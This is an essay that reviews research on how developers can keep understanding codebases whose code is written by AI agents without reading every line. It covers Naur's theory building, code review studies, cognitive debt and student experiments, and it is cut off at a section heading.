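# Maintaining developers' understanding of AI-generated code without reading every line

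## What it takes to understand a codebase, and what reading code provided

A codebase is all the source code and related files of one software system. Developers change it constantly to add features, fix bugs and keep up with the changing needs of the organisation that uses it. For each change, they need to know how the system fits together, why it was built that way, and what the change would affect. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model. Until recently, developers acquired it largely as a by-product of writing code and reading their colleagues' code before it went into use.

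Coding agents have weakened both sources. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task from a written request. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines it by the tools that let a large language model read and write files and run programs. Agents now produce more code than many of their supervisors can read. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew his advice from two years earlier that developers should review every line of generated code. He helps build a coding tool and admits that he is not neutral. He still wants a person to own the decision to release each change. Owning that decision is separate from understanding the code, and both are separate from whether the code works. A program can run well for years without anyone understanding it, and someone may still be accountable for it.

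### How a change reaches a codebase

An agent's change usually goes through the process that developers created for reviewing each other's work. The agent edits a working copy of the code and runs automated tests, which execute the code and compare the results with the expected ones. The developer or the agent then opens a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the shared codebase after review. Reviewers see a diff, which shows what the change adds and removes. They comment, the author revises, and the change is merged after someone approves it.

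According to its own account of its engineering practice, Google splits approval of a code change into three parts. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable. An owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there. An engineer qualified in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person often fills all three roles.

In line-by-line review, a person reads every changed line before the merge. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* has this rule, and tells reviewers to open the whole file where the diff gives too little context. *What to look for in a code review*, a guide to Google's practice, also says reviewers should read every line and understand what all the code does, but lets them skim data files and generated code. That exemption suits older code generators, which people could certify, but as Osmani points out, an agent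 does not reliably give the same answer twice.

In structure-level review, a person judges a change by the components, interfaces and dependencies it alters, without reading every line. Google's code owners already review partly in this way, although someone else still reads the lines and checks the details. The owners ask whether a change will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise for it.

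*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the difference between line-by-line and structure-level review. A developer whose website takes catering requests through a form asks an agent to add a confirmation email. A line-by-line reviewer would read the new function, check that it takes the address from the right field, and ask what happens to the customer's request if the mail server fails to respond. A structure-level reviewer would look at a map of the system and expect changes in two places, request handling and notifications. If the map also showed a change to the login or payment modules, the reviewer would open those and find out why.

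A reviewer who checks a change against a map of the codebase and one who reads the diff line by line can each miss problems the other would catch. A wrong condition that sends an email twice doesn't change the map. If an agent writes a second mailing routine beside an existing one, every line of the diff may look right.

The two reviews also draw on different knowledge. In Sahni and colleagues' summary of the older research, implementation-level knowledge covers the order in which instructions run, the path data takes, and how the code expresses each feature. Architecture-level knowledge covers the major parts of the system and the design decisions behind them. A developer can have either without the other. The owner of the catering site may know that the form depends on the mail service but not what the code does with a malformed address. A newcomer who has studied the mailing function closely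 may not know what else calls it.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He thought this knowledge went beyond anything programmers could write down. Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory if they can do certain things intelligently and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, knows the equations and also recognises that they apply to both pendulums and planets.

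Naur named three abilities that a programmer gains from holding a program's theory and cannot get from its documents. First, the programmer can explain how the program relates to the world, by saying which activity each part handles and where in the program text any given activity appears, if at all. Second, the programmer can explain why each part is the way it is. Third, when someone asks for a change, the programmer can see which existing facility the request resembles, and therefore where the change belongs. Naur held that no set of rules could replace this last ability, because people recognise similar situations much as they recognise similar faces or tunes, without criteria that they could state.

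His main evidence was a story about a compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer, and received the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the structure, although the documentation discussed them at length. Group A spotted the problem at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it useless.

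Group B's patches might well have worked, which is awkward for anyone who checks code only by its behaviour. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways, all correct in their external behaviour. All of them would pass the same tests, and only someone who has the theory can tell which ones extend it naturally and which are foreign additions to the program.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it impossible to re-establish a theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, added in 2026 that a theory is usually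 split among many developers. She calls what teams accumulate when they lose it "cognitive debt".

Two recent papers dispute Naur's pessimism about written records. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, so the theory must be kept outside them, chiefly in the code, where machines can execute and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-composed natural language is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory. Naur relied on a handful of cases, from his own experience or from people who took part, and had no comparison with a team that worked from better documents. His phrase "strictly impossible" goes further than that evidence allows. However, *Knowledge as Code* shows only that agents need the theory recorded, not that code can record it, and group B had trouble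 even though its documents discussed the design. Even a perfect written record would help the agent first, and the person responsible for the software would still have to learn what is in it.

### What developers got from code review

If Naur was right, reading a program was never enough to acquire its theory, and a new programmer also had to work closely with people who already had it. Code review provided some of that contact, and the best-known evidence of what programmers shared during review comes from Microsoft.

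Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject. Of the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for doing reviews, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects. Most of these dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong expression in a condition, and just six raised a high-level problem. The largest group, 165 comments (29%), proposed improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused code. The second-largest group consisted of questions and answers through which reviewers tried to understand the change.

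Osmani concludes from the 14% figure that review was never mostly about bugs, and describes the remaining comments as teaching, shared context, better approaches and team norms. The figures support a more modest conclusion. Tidying was the largest category, and some interviewees complained that colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy. Only 12 comments pointed the author to something to learn from. Counting comments also gives a remark about a security hole the same weight as one about a variable name. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, all from one company's review tool.

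The interviews and surveys are better evidence of learning than the review comments, since reviewers can learn something without commenting on it. All but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked about it. One manager used reviews to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts knew.

Bacchelli and Bird also found that understanding was the main difficulty of review, which may matter more for agent-written code than the 14%. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. About 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Review took time and prior knowledge, but working through one change also prepared reviewers for the next. When the diff and its description were not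 enough, reviewers ran the code, sent emails or, in 20% to 40% of cases, went to talk to the author. That conversation changes when the author is an agent, and Sahni and colleagues note that a developer may see that a dependency has moved but never find out why.

Google likewise values review less for catching errors than for checking whether other engineers can understand a change and whether it will still make sense as the codebase grows. The reviewer is often the first person besides the author to try to understand the change, and many later readers would have asked the same questions. When an agent has written the code, the reviewer may be the first person to look at it. Google also values review because it encourages engineers to regard the code as common property, and because it leaves a record they can consult years later to find out when a pattern was introduced and what people said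 about it.

Reading code had limits well before AI agents began writing it. According to *Modern Code Review*, which draws on studies at Microsoft, Cisco and elsewhere, a reviewer's effectiveness drops steeply once a pull request exceeds 200 to 400 lines. Requiring someone to read every line therefore does not guarantee that anyone has understood the code.

### Supervising work that one no longer does

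Developers who have an agent write their code, and then do much of the reading too, become supervisors of an automatic process. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes that position, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Because these failures are unusual, the operator needs more skill than average to handle them, but has had less practice than before automation.

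Operators who supervise an automated process lose several kinds of knowledge. People readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have.

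Monitoring a system does not make up for no longer operating it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She remarked that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have no good basis for deciding which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because human judgement was not adequate to the task.

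She proposed that operators spend a short time at the controls in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She was less sure about better displays. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to work out its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display they could take in without thinking. This was speculation, but it is quite relevant to any tool that summarises code for people who have not read it.

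The comparison with software holds only in part. Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on time pressure, and she concedes at the end that people who work without it can be impressive problem solvers. A developer who has to change an unfamiliar module often has hours or days, and can read the code then. A developer called at night to fix a failing service is in much the same position as her plant operator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents, citing what it calls emerging evidence. The paper raises particular concern about learners, who may never develop the skills that supervision requires. It also warns that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language.

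A team that stops reading every line can replace some of what reading provided. Tests and automated reviewers, which are AI systems that read proposed changes and report defects, can look for faults, and a named person can still approve each merge. It is less clear who then learns how the system works, who could explain why it was built that way, and who stays practised enough to repair it when the agent cannot. Working software is little evidence either way, because on Naur's account a program can keep producing useful results long after its theory has been lost. Finding out which of these functions survive requires evidence from teams and experiments that have tried working without reading every line.

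## A student team that could no longer change its own software

Margaret-Anne Storey formed her idea of cognitive debt while teaching Startup Studio, a fourth-year course at the University of Victoria. Teams of software engineering and business students have 12 or 13 weeks to come up with a product, build it, and find users. In earlier years, teams struggled to get even a minimal version into use, she recalled in the Tech Lead Journal interview *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*. In September 2025, her teaching assistant, who had spent a whole term on such a product the year before, showed the class how to rebuild it with AI in a few minutes. Storey urged the teams to work the same way. She also told them to test their code and write down their requirements and architectural decisions.

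The teams had first versions within a few weeks. In comments that Storey showed in an April 2026 keynote, students at week four praised clean, reusable code and an interface that looked exactly as they had imagined it. By week eight, they wrote that small changes were hard, that they had scrapped everything, and that doing the work themselves would have been quicker. One team came to a halt in week seven or eight because even simple changes broke something unexpected.

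When Storey first described the case in February 2026, she wrote that the students had blamed technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. In later interviews she said she had assumed the same. She changed her mind after questioning the team. The students could not explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to work together, and they did not seem to know which of them knew about which part. When she asked why the product had a particular feature, they looked at each other blankly. She concluded that they had lost their shared understanding of the program, which Naur called its theory. Their agents could not make up for this loss because the team had recorded too little of its goals and decisions.

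The students' answers are good evidence that they did not understand their software, but weaker evidence that this is why they could not change it. Changes that break distant parts of a program are also a common symptom of bad structure, and Storey says AI had also made the students' technical debt build up faster. She relied on conversations and weekly logs, which are not enough to separate the two causes. An experienced outsider might have separated them by studying the code and trying one of the changes. If the outsider had also broken something, the structure would have been at least partly to blame.

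In another interview, Aviator's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Generated Code* (2026), Storey described a team, possibly the same one, in which only the student who had supervised the AI knew the code it wrote. The others could not work on it. But supervising the AI had not given that student a good enough mental model of the code to make a requested change, and every attempt broke something else.

A worksheet from October 2025 suggests how a team can miss this. Storey had asked the teams to list their technical and cognitive debts and decide whether to keep their prototype, improve it or start afresh. In a completed copy she showed in her keynote, one team listed as its cognitive debt that one person understood the code well and the others did not. The team seems to have found this reassuring, since it planned to use that person's knowledge to build more robust features. It also described the code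 as brittle and buggy after any change.

### Three kinds of debt

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, drew on the episode to develop a "triple debt" model. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people, and grows when a team loses shared understanding faster than it rebuilds it. Intent debt is in documents and other records, and arises when they are missing or leave out the goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents need to change the system safely.

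Each debt can occur without the other two. Suppose two developers maintain a website that takes catering requests through a form. To meet a launch date, they copied the price list into three files, so every price change now takes three edits. Both of them know this and a note explains it, so they have only technical debt. Now suppose an agent built the site cleanly, with good tests and a full record of every decision, but neither developer has studied any of it. They have only cognitive debt, and can't say what would happen if they replaced the mail service. Finally, suppose the code is tidy and both developers know it thoroughly, including that the form rejects orders at less than 48 hours' notice because the kitchen has to buy ingredients. If they have never written this down, they have only intent debt, and an agent asked to make ordering easier may remove the limit.

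Real teams rarely have such clean cases. Storey argues that people who cannot find out what a system is for form poor mental models of it, which lead to bad design decisions and code that is harder to understand. Her students had all three debts, so the model describes their condition better than it explains which debt stopped them. The model is more useful for showing how a team's technical debt may fall while its other two debts rise, since agents can already tidy code and write tests. Measures of code quality would show only the improvement.

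### Competing definitions

Kosmyna and colleagues used the phrase "cognitive debt" before Storey did, for reduced neural engagement in people who wrote with AI assistance. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) cites their work for the term. In October 2025, the same month Storey began using it with her students, the programmer Simon Willison posted a passage on his blog about "the cognitive debt of LLM-laden coding", a complaint about colleagues who submit AI-written code that they have only skimmed (Willison, 2025). Storey's post of February 2026 brought the term into wider use, and Willison (2026) quoted from it within a week.

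A blog post by jduncan (2025) credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman of the training company Codemanship, who wrote that it occurs when "teams produce code faster than they can understand it". In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defined it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone genuinely understands. He treats the two terms as synonyms and uses Storey's student team as his example.

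Other writers separate the two terms. Storey uses "comprehension debt" for what an individual fails to understand and "cognitive debt" for what a team loses over time, although Gorman defined comprehension debt in terms of teams. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) applies "cognitive debt" to individuals, defining it as the erosion of recall, comprehension and ownership when AI does a person's work. Storey's own usage is not quite consistent. She told Aviator that she does not speak of "my cognitive debt", but told Tech Lead Journal that when she generated code herself, she was accumulating it much faster than before.

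Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, concede in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) that cognitive debt is "loosely defined". Their working definition is the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that their current or future work requires. Osmani counts all code that nobody understands as debt, whereas they count it only if the team needs to understand it for that work. Their definition is more plausible, since no large team ever understood all its code, but it is harder to apply, because a team seldom knows in advance what it will need to know.

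Understanding Data's *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026) goes further, remarking that debt one can refinance at zero percent is not really debt. If developers could recover an understanding of any module with little effort whenever they needed it, they would lose little by not having it now. Storey's students had the code and capable agents, but still could not recover enough understanding to make a simple change. Some of what they lacked was probably not in the code. Storey gives the example of a team that decides against building a feature because of its risks, a decision that may leave no trace in the program.

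Storey admits that human teams forget their code too. She once wrote a visualisation tool, left it for three months while she taught, and could not remember how it worked. Developers have also long copied solutions from the internet without understanding them. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, adds that nobody has ever understood everything, and that developers need the right layer of understanding for the decision at hand. Storey agrees, but she thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and be harder to notice when people accept generated code without the learning that came from writing it. Her argument is reasonable, but she has not measured how fast the gap grows.

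Some of her readers replied that cognitive debt is simply a failure of engineering discipline, which clear specifications, testing and rigorous review would prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but says AI makes it so easy to add structure to a program that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down to keep up with it. The student case supports both views, because the students had been too hurried to follow her advice about writing things down. Willison, an experienced programmer, is a better example for her side. He reported getting lost in his own projects after he had agents build entire features and didn't review the code.

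### What practitioners report

Tavantzis and colleagues looked for similar experiences in what software practitioners had published between February 2025 and September 2026. They found 135 candidate sources, screened them for relevance, scored them for quality and kept 76. These were 58 articles by practitioners, 11 pieces from companies or vendors, five preprints, an industry report and a technical document. The researchers then sorted statements from each source into themes.

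Many of the causes practitioners named relate to pace. Agents produce code faster than a team can form a mental model of it, deadlines push teams to accept it, and reviewers read less deeply as the volume grows. Polished output also makes people less careful. One developer described feeling that a neat AI-assisted pull request seemed fine. Others pointed out that colleagues can still consult a departed engineer's notes, messages and memory, but an agent leaves none of these when its session ends.

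The reported consequences usually appear when someone has to change or repair the software. One writer said that a fix that takes ten minutes for someone who understands the system can become a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Practitioners described engineers avoiding code they no longer trust, and a few people ending up with all the work that needs deep knowledge. Some reported anxiety, fading skills and slower training of new colleagues. One found that writing code took less time but reviewing it took more, so changes reached users no sooner.

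These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers acknowledge this and therefore give no counts for their themes. Their main search required a phrase such as "cognitive debt" or "loss of understanding", so a team that stopped reading its code and had no trouble was unlikely to appear. The sources are also not fully independent of Storey's work. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after her post, and many of the accounts respond to it, although the researchers excluded those that only restated her position. The review is therefore best read as a list of problems to look for, and it does not confirm that cognitive debt is widespread.

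### What Storey's remedies would cost

The most demanding suggestion in Storey's February post is that at least one person on the team should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. This requires more than line-by-line review, and it limits a team's output to what its members can absorb. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a developer whose agents change 4,000 lines in a day would need ten hours just to read them. The developer would have to limit how much code the agents write. One practitioner in the review already does this by never generating more code than they can review in one sitting.

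One person per change may also be too few. In LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), Storey says that a team with clean, well-tested code still has cognitive debt if the understanding is concentrated in one person. The rule would allow this, since the agent's supervisor could be the only person who understands the code. Requiring a second person to understand each change would roughly double the effort. Some practitioners would save effort by requiring less understanding of some code than of other code. One wants especially strong human ownership of authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations, and another accepts a shallower understanding of prototypes that the team will throw away. Someone must still know the system well enough to notice when a change touches a sensitive area.

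Meetings take less time. Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write, and retrospectives in which the team labels each component on an architecture diagram with the name of someone who really understands it, if anyone does. An hour-long meeting takes five working hours from a team of five, however much code the agents have produced. That hour covers a smaller share of the system as output grows, but the team can at least see from the unlabelled components where to look. Explaining can also improve the design. While describing the architecture of one of her own tools, Storey realised that she should have built part of it differently.

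She also suggests having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements, so that the team can rebuild its understanding. Generating the second version takes little effort, but it gives the team more unfamiliar code to study. The team benefits only if people compare the two versions themselves.

Her remaining remedy is to record the reasons for decisions when the team makes them, since they may be impossible to recover later. She warns against leaving this to AI, because generated documents can make a team appear to understand when it doesn't. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for recording these reasons. Developers mark goals, decisions, pieces of code and open questions on a map, and link them into explanatory routes. AI looks for missing or outdated entries, and by default a person writes the explanations.

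Her own use of the tool gives some idea of the effort it takes. In one evening of AI-assisted work on it, she made more than 20 commits (saved sets of changes) and recorded none of them on the map. The next day the tool's AI found that one of her new design decisions contradicted a written record she still had marked as accepted, so a new collaborator would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Her records had fallen behind the code in one evening, even though she was working alone and had designed the tool to prevent this problem. She put off the correction for some days and found it tedious even with AI assistance, though it helped her pick up the project again some weeks later. She does not yet claim that the tool reduces cognitive debt.

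## An experiment in which students built a website with a coding agent

Storey had no second team that wrote the same product without agents, so she could not tell how much of her students' trouble came from the way they worked. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur et al., 2026) reports such a comparison on a much smaller scale. The study recruited 59 computer science students, analysed the results of 54, and randomly assigned each student to build a website with one of two AI systems. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the student had to write the code.

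The researchers measured separately whether the website worked, what the student knew about its code, and whether the student could extend it later without the agent. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* that teachers have often taken passed tests as a sign that students understand the code they changed. This was more reasonable when students had to write the code themselves.

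### The game and the questions

Students had 50 minutes to turn starter code into "zic-zac-zoe", an invented variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Players A and B place two symbols per turn, and a player wins with five in a row, across or down but not diagonally. The page also needed a status line showing whose turn it was or who had won.

Both AI systems used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The agent changed the files and then described its changes in one or two sentences. The chatbot could show at most three lines of code at a time and had instructions to refuse to write game logic or debug pasted code. Ordinary chatbots are much more helpful. The experiment therefore compares students who had an agent write their code with students who wrote it themselves with a little help. No group worked without AI.

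Each student then answered twelve questions about their own code, of four types:

- Name questions mixed real names from the student's code with invented ones. A student whose code had a function called `playTurn` might also see `endTurn`, which did not exist.
- Recognition questions showed two snippets that do the same thing and asked which one was in the student's file. One might go through the board by row and column, and the other through a single list of 25 squares.
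- Purpose questions asked what a piece of code was for. The function `renderBoard`, for example, keeps the displayed board in line with the current state of the game. One wrong option was that it saves the board for later.
- Change questions asked what would happen if someone altered one detail. If the status line's identifier became `game-status` and the rest of the site stayed the same, the line would never update, because the game's code would still look for the old identifier.

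The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Question type | Agent group | Chatbot group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognition | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Change | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

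Averaged over the four question types, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The widest gap was on recognition questions, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. These questions mostly test memory for the wording of code, which people naturally remember if they typed it. A developer could do badly on them and still know how the system works. The gap on purpose questions is more worrying, because a developer who doesn't know what a function is for will have trouble deciding whether to change it.

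The two groups did about equally well on the change questions, which come closest to testing what a developer needs to know before modifying a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how the website behaves but not its code. But both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so the questions can't have been very easy. Students could also see the relevant code while they answered, and may have worked out the effect of a change from general knowledge of web pages, although the same was true of the purpose questions. No question covered why the code was built as it was, so the experiment did not test the second of Naur's three abilities.

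### Why the extension scores came out close

After the questions, students had 20 minutes to extend their websites without the agent. They had to colour A's symbols red and B's blue, let a player win by taking all four corners, and add a button that resets the game. Only 16% said they had expected to have to change their code.

The agent group scored about four percentage points higher than the chatbot group, after adjusting for what students already knew about web programming, although the chatbot group should have done better if understanding were all that mattered. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

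The agent group had started the extension with better websites. An AI model marked each extension against twelve rules, and a site automatically failed six of them if it had no logic for placing symbols or for detecting a win. Students whose first website lacked this logic had to add it in the same 20 minutes or lose those marks, however well they knew their code.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a head start can hide a disadvantage. Suppose each group has ten students, and every first website is either working or faulty. In the agent group, eight students have working websites and average 70% on the extension, and the two with faulty ones average 30%. In the chatbot group, four students have working websites and average 80%, and the six with faulty ones average 40%. Chatbot users score ten points higher than agent users whether their first website worked or not. The agent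 group still has the higher overall average, 62% to 56%, because more of its students started from a working website.

The researchers' estimates from the real data have the same pattern. The agent group gained about 18 points from its better first websites and lost about 20 from its lower comprehension. Another six points in its favour have no identified source and may be due to chance. Without its better first websites, the agent group would have been about 14 points behind.

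This reversal is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the outset, but students from each group who built equally good websites may still have differed. A chatbot user who got the whole game working in 50 minutes was probably more able or more determined than an agent user who did the same, and so might have done better on the extension. The researchers adjusted for students' scores on a short web programming test taken beforehand, but such a test can capture only part of this difference.

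Still, the close scores suggest that someone can make a small change to a program they don't know well if its code is good. Both groups added about 20 lines of JavaScript, which held the game's logic. Storey's students had to keep changing their products for weeks, but this experiment included only one round of changes, so it cannot show how long good starting code would make up for weak understanding.

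### Habits, skill and preference

Balepur and colleagues also compared the 27 agent users with one another. Random assignment does not cover this comparison, because the students chose their own habits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise notes that researchers running trials of AI assistance generally randomise the interface people receive, not how they think or behave when they use it.

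Students copied about four in five of their prompts from the requirements on the task sheet. The 25 students who did this averaged 65% on the comprehension questions, which is close to the average for the whole group because nearly everyone pasted requirements. Nine students at some point worded a request in terms of the code, for instance by naming a variable and the page element that should display it, and they averaged 74%. Students have to look at the code to name a variable in it, so such prompts may be a result of understanding the code as much as a cause of it.

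Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely also tended to score higher on comprehension. Six students sometimes sent a new prompt while edits were still pending, which accepted those edits automatically, and these students averaged 62%. Twenty used a button that accepted all changes and averaged 66%. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, but they had also scored higher on the test of prior knowledge than the students who let edits through automatically. Automatic acceptance was still associated with lower comprehension after the researchers adjusted for that knowledge. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group, which averaged 84%.

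Agent users understood their code better when their JavaScript files were simpler, with fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. The result for comments is surprising, because several students said comments had helped them with the extension. One explained that comments showed where to add features but did not make up for never having fully reviewed the code. Students with long files may have handed more of the work to the agent, in which case the length did not cause their poor understanding.

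Students who knew more about web programming at the start also understood their websites better, and students with a better understanding did better on the extension. The researchers found no reliable sign that prior skill helped with the extension by leading to a better first website.

Students generally knew how well they understood their code, and their own ratings correlated with their test scores, but they still preferred the agent. Even students in the chatbot group rated using the agent for a new task 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.7 for using the chatbot and 4.1 for switching between the two. Students liked the agent because it was quick and easy. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Some saw no need to review its changes when they could look at the finished page, and one rarely reviewed them despite believing that this would be harmful in the long run. These choices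 were reasonable for a short task that most of the students did not expect to return to.

Professional tools seem to encourage similar habits. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers work on unfamiliar existing code with two versions of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that acts as an agent. With the agent, developers took 61.7% less time and reported a much lower workload, but their code was not significantly more correct. They also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. The study did not measure how well the developers understood the code.

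Balepur and colleagues recommend changing the agents, because they doubt that users will give up convenience to gain understanding. An agent could recognise when a user has pasted in a requirement and ask them to look at the code and reword the request in technical terms, or even refuse to continue until they do. It could also involve users more actively in review and write shorter, more readable code. The researchers would like AI developers to train models to support users' understanding as well as to complete tasks.

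Nobody has yet tested whether these changes would work. The case for them is based largely on the habits of 27 students. A user who has to reword a prompt may learn the right terms without learning how the code works, and users might also respond to refusals by switching to an agent that refuses less often. Tools that explain code or quiz developers on it serve the same purpose and don't have to delay the work.

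### Learning a library and knowing one's own code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied more experienced programmers. It gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several operations at once in Python, which none of them had used before. In one task they wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and in the other a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The assistant could see their code and would write the full solution if asked.

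Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging. Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap than 4.15 points out of 27. Anthropic also describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

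The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 participants without AI ran out of time. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging. During the tasks, participants without AI had encountered a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. They had also encountered more errors involving Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin suggest that solving these errors taught them the library. This explanation fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors to test it.

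Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. Four people who left all the code to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who gradually came to do so averaged 35%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code did worst, at 24%, and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and three who requested code together with explanations averaged 68%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86%.

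The last pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand code after an agent has written it, but two people are far too few to rely on. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the experiment's estimate of AI's average effect is causal, but its comparison of patterns is only descriptive. Another reason for caution is that in Balepur and colleagues' results, the six students who asked their agent to explain the code or its own abilities averaged 64% on comprehension, the lowest of any prompting style. They may have asked when they were already lost.

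The two experiments tested different kinds of knowledge. One tested knowledge of Trio, a documented library that works the same way in every program, so a developer who learns it can use it in the next job. The other tested knowledge of one's own code, which covers particular choices, such as which function updates the status line, that often nobody has written down. A developer who supervises an agent needs some of both, because someone who knows Trio may not know how the agent has used it in a given system, and someone who knows which component a change belongs in may be unable to tell whether the agent has used the library correctly.

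*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Renzella, 2026) also measures what students remember afterwards. Of 55 students who wrote three short programs in C, those using ChatGPT scored 89% on the code and those using ordinary web search scored 69%. On a recall test immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group did not forget noticeably more over those two days, so it had probably learned less while writing the programs.

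### Students who could have read everything

The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a student could have read one in under 20 minutes, so most of the agent users could have read all their code and chose not to. Developers whose agents produce thousands of lines a day don't have that choice, but Balepur and colleagues did not test any alternative to reading. No group learned to review code at the level of its structure, and a three-file website has little structure to review. The results therefore apply mainly to people who accept generated code without any method of checking it.

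The comprehension questions would also have put structure-level reviewers at a disadvantage. A reviewer might not recognise a loop from their own file but still know that the reset button has to clear both the board and the status line. A fairer test would use a larger system, train one group in structure-level review, and ask participants where a new feature belongs and what else it would affect.

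GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models by late 2026. A stronger agent would probably have produced better first websites and given students even less reason to look at the code. It might also have written clearer code and explained it better, so students could have understood the code either better or worse. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less participation, but they did not test an agent. Balepur and colleagues did not ask students to find faults in code that the agent had written. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues on self-written, generated and unfamiliar code is closer to that problem.

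## An experiment in finding errors in self-written, generated and unfamiliar code

When generated code fails and the AI cannot repair it, a developer has to find the error. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people find errors in code they wrote themselves, code they produced with an AI chatbot, and code they had never seen. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who all knew some Java.

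### Three problems and thirteen planted errors

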